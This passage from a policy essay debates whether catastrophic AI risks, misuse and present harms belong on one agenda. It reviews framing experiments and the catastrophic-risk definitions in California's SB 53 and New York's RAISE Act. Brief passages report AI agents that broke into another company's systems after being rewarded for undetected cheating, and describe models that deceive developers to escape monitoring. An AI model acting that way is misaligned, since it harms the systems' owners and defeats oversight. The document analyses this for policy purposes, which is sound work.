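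The case of the renamed British institute partly supports the reply. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, so that it could look for vulnerabilities before companies deployed the models in critical infrastructure. They urge the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to treat such access as a source of security, growth and bargaining power. By then Britain had also brought together more than 100 experts for the International AI Safety Report, with advisers nominated by over 30 governments. However, the institute had built much of its expertise while it was still called a safety institute, so the new name may have protected its access without being the reason it got that access.

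The reply works best for measures that make a country safer without slowing it down, such as testing models and securing their weights. It is much weaker for a joint moratorium or a single international project to build advanced AI. *Against Aschenbrenner* predicts that a national security frame would rule out both. A government that has told voters they must win a race will find it hard to explain why everyone should stop.

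## The case for keeping the risks apart, and proposals for a limited alliance

Critics who think that donors, companies or governments put AI risks on one agenda may still believe that the risks belong together. Others object to the joint agenda itself. Critical scholars, who study how technology reflects and deepens inequality, argue that the word "safety" hides who gets hurt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI mostly makes older dangers worse, and that the fields that already handle those dangers should continue to do so.

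Suppose someone with a little laboratory training asks a chatbot for help making a deadly virus. Officials can treat this as an AI safety problem and work on the chatbot, or as a biosecurity problem and work on the laboratories, suppliers and hospitals. The biosecurity work would be useful whoever had given the advice.

### Safety for whom

Tech Policy Press compares California's SB 1047 with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Under the blueprint, a system is safe if its ordinary use carries an acceptable risk, and the dangers include discrimination. SB 1047 mainly addressed mass casualties and huge financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. For example, a chatbot that refused every question about viruses would ease the main worry behind SB 1047, but it could still fail the blueprint if a hospital used it to rank patients and it ranked poorer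 ones lower.

At the time of the Bletchley summit, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, asked whether it was not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes. Tech Policy Press reads her question as "safety for whom?" That question matters because hiring and welfare systems can hurt women, minorities and poor people even when they work exactly as their operators intend. People who fear extinction may think it is beside the point, because extinction would affect everyone.

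This argument is strongest for harms that institutions cause through everyday use of AI, and it applies less well to the virus. An epidemic hits people unequally, depending on their work, housing and access to doctors, but a fairer health service would not stop someone from starting one.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) shows how far the critics are from the other camps by comparing one manifesto from each of three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents people who fear extinction, and Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with marginalised communities, represents the critical scholars.

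MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments can halt its development. Andreessen expects abundance and believes more technology can solve any material problem. DAIR hopes for technology that serves the communities it has so far harmed, and wants people to be free to refuse a system even if it works.

MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR also disagree about science. In MIRI's account, AI takes over discovery and advances beyond what humans understand. Andreessen sees science and technology as a source of both moral and material progress. DAIR regards research as political and wants community partners to help choose the questions and be paid for their work.

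On human agency, MIRI sees a narrow window in which states could act together. Andreessen relies on entrepreneurs and markets and sees regulators mostly as an obstacle, while DAIR looks to organised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as nearly fixed unless people accept its own remedy. That standard is easy to meet, since almost any warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. One text per camp is also a small sample. But the comparison shows why a shared list of risks would not settle much. Faced with the virus, MIRI might worry about an AI that made it unprompted, Andreessen might expect AI to supply the vaccine, and DAIR might ask who had controlled the research.

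### AI as an amplifier of older risks

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread through society slowly enough for people and institutions to keep control of it, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies. They still think AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model lacks the context to tell misuse from legitimate use. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask for the same persuasive email as a marketing department. The harm comes from how the criminal combines harmless-looking steps, which the model never receives together. A model strict enough to stop the criminal would therefore refuse many honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters,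 browsers and staff training, though they accept that training models to refuse can deter casual offenders.

They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, arguing that although terrorists will probably find some use for chatbots, this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk. Proponents of the common-cause argument, by contrast, see the model as the best place to act because several dangers arise through it.

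Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero. The uncertainty is like that over the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the matter. Measurements cannot settle the chance of nuclear war in the next decade, because it depends on events that have not happened. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to catch bad judgement early. If a robot tried to steal paperclips after being told to fetch them quickly, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important work.

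The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents complicates this last point, and according to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), the agents also hacked OpenAI. Breakthrough Journal, a magazine sceptical of claims about extinction, replies that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its usual safeguards and given the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment. The agents had also earned rewards in training for cheating that nobody noticed. The bad behaviour did appear in testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but the agents got into another company's systems during the test.

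Even if misalignment proves real, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on many of the same downstream defences, since a well-protected power station is harder for both a criminal and a rogue agent to break into. Their case for keeping the risks apart therefore includes a common remedy, and existing authorities already maintain many of the defences it depends on.

### The virus as two different problems

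If a government treats the virus as an AI safety problem, responsibility will probably go to a technology or commerce ministry, like those behind the British and American AI institutes. Its tools are tests of what models know about biology, training that makes them refuse, checks on users and limits on publishing model weights. Most of the burden falls on AI companies and their customers, including biology students whose harmless questions go unanswered. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this approach appeals to politicians because it puts the burden on the companies that create the risk and the executive can often act alone.

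Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting a company's chatbot only briefly delays attackers who need a model that capable. It would not affect an attacker who can rely on a textbook and a skilled friend.

If the government treated the virus as a biosecurity problem, health and security ministries would normally lead, along with the bodies that regulate laboratories. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders better, officials could track access to dangerous materials, and trusted experts could try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in these defences. Taxpayers, suppliers and laboratories would pay most of the cost. These measures work regardless of where the attacker got the recipe, because making a virus also takes materials, equipment and practical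 skill.

However, a biosecurity official who never tests a chatbot may miss a change in how many people can attempt an attack. The need for practical skill prevents attacks only as long as a model can't talk a beginner through the laboratory work. The experts who look for gaps would also need access to the best models, so the health ministry would need some help from AI companies or the technology ministry.

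A bigger difficulty is that the fields responsible for these risks have often neglected them. In a 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person per year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since the 2009 flu pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor say cybersecurity is worse because its specialists have no tradition of modelling catastrophes and seem uninterested in whether swarms of agents could take over the internet.

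Supporters of a joint agenda can use these facts too. If health ministries have ignored advice for years that would cost little to follow, a frightening new label might finally bring in money. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome the extra urgency but fear that the money would go to fixes for AI models. They don't measure which effect is larger. A government can also screen DNA orders and test chatbots at the same time. The two approaches seriously conflict only over how widely available powerful models should be, because defenders need them too.

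Some people who expect much faster progress also prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that misuse of advanced AI could cause mass deaths. But she thinks that seriously trying to keep such models from most people would fail and damage freedom. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more deeply. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, after which current judgements about its limits would no longer hold. If that prediction is right, defences built for human attackers may not be enough.

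### Sincere warnings that may be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their newsletter essay after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post about it had over 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. People then argued over whether such warnings were true or a corporate trick. Narayanan and Kapoor point out a third possibility, that those giving the warnings believe them but are mistaken.

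The evidence that these warnings are sincere is fairly good. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The survey shows that the fear extends well beyond company executives, but not that the estimates are right. Narayanan and Kapoor, like AlgorithmWatch, regard them as personal judgements.

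They nevertheless agree with the safety movement on a good deal. They credit effective altruists with championing pandemic preparedness, and they think governments spend far too little on protecting society against AI risks. But they reject the inference from these risks to extinction, and they object to calling a biological risk an "AI safety" problem to be solved by aligning models. They also note that the agents' hacks over the summer drew far less attention than Coxon's resignation, although they consider cyberattacks the better-grounded worry.

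People with these views could join a broad movement for protection against AI disasters, but not one that required them to believe in extinction risk. Some people most worried about extinction also want a narrow movement. In Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that preventing AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair are different projects that need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also prefers precise terms, so that someone worried about deepfakes talks about deepfakes.

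Albergotti also reports a worry that if "safety" covers both bioweapons and disputed questions such as content moderation, conservatives may reject all of it as "woke AI". In March 2024 the US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. The institute was later renamed and given a narrower remit, largely because of the change of president, but a narrower original mandate might have been easier to defend.

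### Shared policies without shared reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose an alliance that leaves these disagreements unresolved. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law, where people who can't agree on principles still agree on a particular rule or decision. Such an agreement suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute seems unlikely to end soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters had very different ideas of why people have rights.

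Such an agreement could cover the screening of DNA orders. A biosecurity official can support screening because a terrorist might order the parts of a virus, and someone who fears losing control of AI can support it because an AI agent might place the same order. Neither has to accept the other's reason. Stix and Maas suggest other areas, including norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI and protection against AI-made disinformation.

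They support their proposal with three episodes from the history of technology. A public quarrel between two scientists in 2003 left people with a caricature of nanotechnology and, they argue, reduced the field's political influence. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA, partly because they feared creating new diseases. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. But those scientists also shared a theory of how nuclear deterrence worked, so their success is better evidence for unity than for agreement without common reasons.

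Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind may break down when a new question comes up, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. The worst result would be agreement on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", which would hide the dispute without producing any action.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to offering terms for an agreement. In their first Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they hope that people with very different beliefs can support research on risks, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. But when they wrote their later essay for the institute, they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that experts agreed on, such as transparency and auditing.

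The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a reason for the camps to work together that goes beyond convenience. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise her distinction, a "decisive" existential risk is an open takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, while an "accumulative" one builds gradually as AI causes severe vulnerabilities and erodes economic and political structures. For example, automated disinformation might reduce trust in doctors while cyberattacks weakened hospitals. A virus might then cause a collapse that a stronger society would have avoided. On this view, work against disinformation also helps prevent catastrophe.

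Narayanan and Kapoor share her interest in gradual damage, such as newspapers losing readers to chatbots. But they doubt that such damage would threaten humanity's existence, and they think her account still depends too much on attackers, whereas they worry about ordinary business. Another objection is that if bias matters because it might contribute to a collapse, the harm to a person whom a biased system denies a job is treated as support for an argument about something else. Many critical scholars would find that a poor basis for an alliance. Her account is also hard to test, because almost any social problem could be one of the harms that accumulate.

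### How much "AI safety" should cover

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition of AI safety that would end the separation. It includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. They compare this with two narrower conceptions, one limited to catastrophic harm from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering. They say a good definition should explain what standard safety research has in common and help to reduce harm.

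On the first test, they point out that most technical safety research uses existing models and is not specifically about catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. A researcher who learns to filter out one may learn something about filtering out the other, and the same could be true of instructions for growing a virus.

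On the second test, they argue that a broad field can support whichever projects are likely to prevent the most harm, while a narrow one automatically excludes some good projects. Work on catastrophe that deserved support would still get it. They want companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, conferences to accept both kinds of work, and funders to support research that never mentions extinction.

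Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about training data is convincing for technical research. Their argument about priorities assumes that people in the broad field could roughly agree on how much harm each project would prevent, which the camps dispute. Their definition also leaves out much work on power and legitimacy, which they say does not fit the language of harm reduction. Those questions are central for many critical scholars, who might join the field and find their main concern still outside it. A shared field of research also need not lead to a shared law.

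### Allies who want different things

The practical case for an alliance is that it would bring in more supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates need the wider public and may have to give up some control of their message to win it over. There are many potential recruits. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* describes populists on the left and right who agree on little except that someone should rein in AI. TPR reports that some of President Trump's supporters fear what powerful AI companies could do to the economy.

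People who want to rein in AI have not agreed on a policy, and even the better-informed among them can want opposite things. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor at Harvard, worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a few companies with extremely powerful AI. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he supports a pause in AI development but also wants to stop research on making superintelligent systems serve their creators' goals. Many people who fear extinction consider that research among the most important in the world, but they also disagree with each other. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides them into a camp that wants its own company or country to build superintelligence first, and safely, and a camp that wants nobody to race for it.

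Compromise looks hardest on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available, so that defenders can use it and no single company or government controls it. They admit that this could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if they are wrong about the technology. Restricting access could help contain such a system, but it would concentrate power and leave many users dependent on the same few models. People who had campaigned together for DNA screening would disagree over a ban on publishing any model that could help make a virus.

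## Which framings move the public, and whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Campaigners who want a broad alliance on AI have to decide which dangers to talk about. Critics warn that talk of extinction makes people care less about discrimination and fraud, while some safety advocates worry that it does not move people at all. Researchers have tested both ideas in survey experiments, showing different texts to different groups and comparing their answers.

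### Five headlines about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. They preregistered their hypotheses. The first experiment, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

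One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

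The experiments used three main ratings. Capability was how likely people thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given outcome. Likelihood was how likely they thought the outcome was within ten years, and impact was how significant they thought it would be. In the first experiment, participants rated only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and about all three in the third.

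The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and they adjusted the p-values because testing that many would make some results look significant by chance. A change is usually treated as more than chance if its adjusted p-value is below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
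| Capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
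| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. In most cases, their ratings of present harms also rose slightly or hardly changed. The exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated how much present harms would matter if they happened 0.42 points lower. This fall fits the distraction argument and only just missed the threshold. Perhaps bias looks smaller next to extinction. But the fall did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random from each category. That experiment had no British participants, so it repeated the test only for Americans.

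In the third experiment, people rated existential risks as less likely than present harms but about equal in impact. This is odd, since extinction would kill everyone a biased system could harm. Some participants may not have taken the scenarios literally. In a statistical analysis, answers about existential risks and answers about present harms formed separate clusters, which suggests that people didn't think of them as a single problem.

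People can rate every risk as more worrying at once, but legislatures and foundations have limited time and money. The experiments did not test officials, journalists or funders, and reading five headlines once is very different from years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people who treat AI as human, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes herself qualified the claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

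### Messages that people say would make them act

Someone can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for messages that would lead people to act. They advocate stronger AI regulation, including rules against catastrophic risks, and wanted to know how to build public support for it.

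In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey comparing 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary scale they can rate every message highly.

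Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, with the least variation in scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Officials and researchers often mention AI misuse for weapons and extinction together, but messages about weapons did better.

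This method ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show how persuasive any theme is on its own. With only three messages per theme, one poorly worded message can also distort a theme's average. A single message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The method also relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

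Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why the existential risk framing did poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers draw these ideas from work on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. They also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even around the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

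Trippenbach and colleagues propose deliberate frame bridging. Campaigners would win public support by focusing on jobs and children, then use that support to obtain safety tests, audits and liability rules that could also protect against catastrophe. Present harms would help get catastrophic risks onto the agenda, the reverse of what critics of the extinction storyline fear. They compare the strategy to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". They accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Even an audit requirement might not help much, since an auditor who checks how a chatbot talks to teenagers would not necessarily check whether it could escape its operators' control.

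### Real petitions with few signatures

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. One group read nothing, so that the effect of reading a message could be compared with no message at all. The other participants read one of three statements by an invented politician about AI and automation. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. The experiment was about the economy, so it is not evidence on how people react to warnings of extinction.

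Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the three statements. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points but lowered willingness to sign by 3.5. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points and willingness to sign by 3. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but this holds only for the balanced and optimistic statements.

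The petitions were real and hosted on Change.org. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did. The polling company allowed the link to the petitions only at the end of the survey, and the researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read. The experiment therefore shows how the statements changed people's intentions to sign, but not whether they changed how many people signed. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements' effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

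Given these results, messages about job losses may persuade people more than messages about extinction and still not change what they do.

Battiston and colleagues also use their results to explain why political parties had said so little about AI. Parties look for issues that divide voters, but the statements tended to weaken people's existing views and move support toward the balanced petition. It is also unclear who will gain and lose from AI, so a party can't easily tell which voters to appeal to. They ran the experiment before the 2026 midterm campaign, in which AI played a much larger part.

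### Widespread worry, modest salience

A research proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund calls the difference between concern about AI and participation in campaigns the "mobilization gap". Polls from late 2026 show a similar gap between how much people worry about AI and how highly they rank it against other issues.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, so at least roughly six in ten must have given both answers. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, most people worried about AI harming people on its own, and even more worried about people using it to harm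 others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Very few wanted to stop AI altogether.

Far fewer people treat AI as a voting issue. In the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy and 41% for the environment. AI ranked eleventh out of 16 issues. Pew published these figures in October, the month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. After the November midterms, Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reported on an Associated Press survey of roughly 100,000 voters. About six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote.

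Some of this gap comes from the questions, because people can worry about any number of things but have only one vote in each race. Worried voters also have little reason to switch parties, since few people in the Associated Press and NORC poll thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI. But Pew found that voters who backed Democratic candidates were more likely than those who backed Republicans to call AI very important (54% compared with 34%).

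Many people also expect AI to hurt the country more than it hurts them. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. But in a separate Gallup poll of workers in August 2026, only 27% worried that technology could soon make their own job obsolete (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*), up seven points from a year earlier. A news report on the same poll, dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*, gives the figure as 13% in 2017 and 34% now among workers aged 18 to 44. If personal worry leads people to vote on an issue, AI's salience could still rise considerably.

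Data centres are already a more immediate issue. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike political leaders who support building them nearby, while 8% like such leaders. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% dislike these leaders. But people can oppose a nearby data centre without having a view on AI misuse or loss of control.

### Whose concerns Congress takes up

Politicians may respond to public discussion of an issue even when few people vote on it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied this using about 4.9 million public tweets tagged "#AI", 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify those about innovation, international competition or ethics. The ethics category covered safety as well as bias and inequality.

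Members of Congress sent an average of 6.7 tweets a week about AI. In weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, they sent about 1.5 more, an increase of 22%. The increase was 20% for tweets about innovation, 13% for ethics (not statistically significant) and close to zero for international competition. Tweets by Congress had little effect on the public. A second method, which looked for effects in later weeks, gave roughly the same pattern.

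The ethics result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Congress sent only 413 tweets on ethics in three years, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect. People who tag their tweets "#AI" are also not typical of the public, and an outside event could prompt both them and Congress to tweet.

The trends over time may be more revealing. The share of Congress's tweets about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Something other than this part of the public must have driven most of the rise in Congress. Possible causes include the press, advocacy groups and officials themselves, and the study can't separate all of these. It also ends before ChatGPT and has no category for catastrophe, so it is at best a precedent for what happened in 2023.

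### What the news covers

Journalists might neglect present harms to cover the risk of extinction, even if their readers would not neglect them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported at least one harm from AI. The articles were published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Two researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand to develop a list of categories, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

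About half of the articles (50.6%) dealt with societal risks, mainly economic effects and deception, and 32.9% dealt with legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, which included loss of control, appeared in 7.2%, and environmental risks in 1.9%. An article could fall into several categories. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%).

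Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, this would have reduced coverage of present harms only slightly. But these figures are averages over nearly three years, so they could hide a brief shift around the extinction statement of May 2023. They also count a short item the same as a front-page story that ministers read. Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they had selected, often because of paywalls. They also dropped categories that the software handled poorly, including technical failures, so the study can't show how much attention accidents received.

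### How a weak public message could reach governments

Extinction was the least persuasive theme in the message test and a small part of news coverage, yet governments discussed catastrophic risks at Bletchley in 2023. Voters therefore probably didn't put these risks on the agenda. This favours the accounts that begin with small groups, whether researchers and their funders, companies or officials. It doesn't help much in choosing between those accounts, because any of these groups could have persuaded a minister without persuading the public.

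Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against one part of the case against AI companies. If executives hoped that warnings of extinction would make ordinary people stop caring about bias, the warnings probably failed, though executives could still have gained influence over ministers. Schiff's findings give modest support to the view that governments had reasons of their own, since members of Congress followed the public on innovation, a goal they already had, but not clearly on ethics.

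The evidence is mixed on whether to address the risks together. People's answers about catastrophe and present harms form separate clusters, as critics of a joint agenda might expect. But large majorities want the government both to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Most people would therefore not have to give up one concern to support an alliance, though getting them to act on either would be harder.

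## Whether governments now share one list of risks and remedies

People who fear both catastrophe and job loss can ask for action on both without defining either, but a legislature must specify which dangers a law covers, and a regulator must decide what companies have to do about each one. Their texts therefore provide evidence on the first three signs of consolidation: whether people in different venues list the same risks, whether they attach the same policy instruments to them, and whether governments assign public bodies to handle them.

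### Counting problems and solutions in Germany

Political scientists have developed a way to measure the first two signs and tried it on German debates about AI. They compared debates from November 2017 to November 2019, roughly a year on either side of Germany's national AI strategy, in the press, the federal parliament and a government consultation with interest groups. They identified 1,035 statements about AI in a random sample of 281 articles from two national newspapers, 356 contributions by members of parliament and 818 comments on the strategy.

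For each statement, they recorded the speaker, the policy issue and the instrument mentioned. They used 21 issues, such as health, labour and civil rights, and five kinds of instrument: action by private bodies, information and education, cooperation, investment and incentives, and regulation. Each time a speaker mentioned an issue and an instrument together, the link between the two grew by one. A member of parliament's call for subsidies to retrain workers, for example, would strengthen the link between labour and investment. They treated the issues and instruments with the most connections as the most central in that venue.

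The researchers conclude that Germans had begun to discuss the same problems but not yet the same solutions. Technology, commerce and education were central issues in all three venues, though the press paid more attention to civil rights and health. Among policy instruments, newspapers mostly carried calls for private action and regulation, while participants in the consultation favoured information and regulation, and members of parliament favoured investment and information. In the second year, regulation became more important in both parliament and the press, which the researchers take as tentative evidence that the two agendas were converging.

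The categories may partly explain the agreement on issues, since almost any debate about AI will touch on technology. The debates also predate ChatGPT and the spread of the storyline about catastrophe, and none of the 21 issues covers misuse or loss of control. The study is mainly useful as a method and a baseline. If official texts now list the same dangers and prescribe the same tools for them, policy has moved well beyond the German debate of 2019.

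### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 (2025) combines a scale of harm with a kind of conduct. The harm is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must do at least one of three things:

1. give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
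2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
3. evade the control of its developer or user

The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the harm and the conduct in one list, but the law requires both.

Help with weapons is mostly misuse, and evading control is loss of control. Cyberattacks are harder to classify, because a criminal may have set the model going, but the attack counts only if nobody meaningfully supervises what the model does next. If a gang used a frontier model to rob banks and steered it at every step, the theft would fall outside the definition, even if it cost billions. The legislature's opening findings are less exact. They attribute catastrophic risks to both malicious uses and malfunctions and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control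 as examples, so they join misuse and loss of control more fully than the definition does.

The definition requires a single incident, so it excludes harm that builds up over many decisions, such as years of discrimination by a hiring program. It also excludes information that people can get in much the same form without a foundation model. This exception partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a chatbot is only one of the places an attacker can look for help.

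California applies the same requirements to all three kinds of conduct. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it reduces the risk and how it protects its model weights. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. One set of documents therefore deals with both weapons and loss of control, which is specific enough to meet the second sign, although each company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

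The incident-reporting rules treat the two dangers differently. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If a terrorist gets expert help from a model but the police arrest him before he harms anyone, the developer does not have to report it under this rule. But the developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

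The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version of the bill required that harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that the earlier version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that negotiators replaced much of its text with California's.

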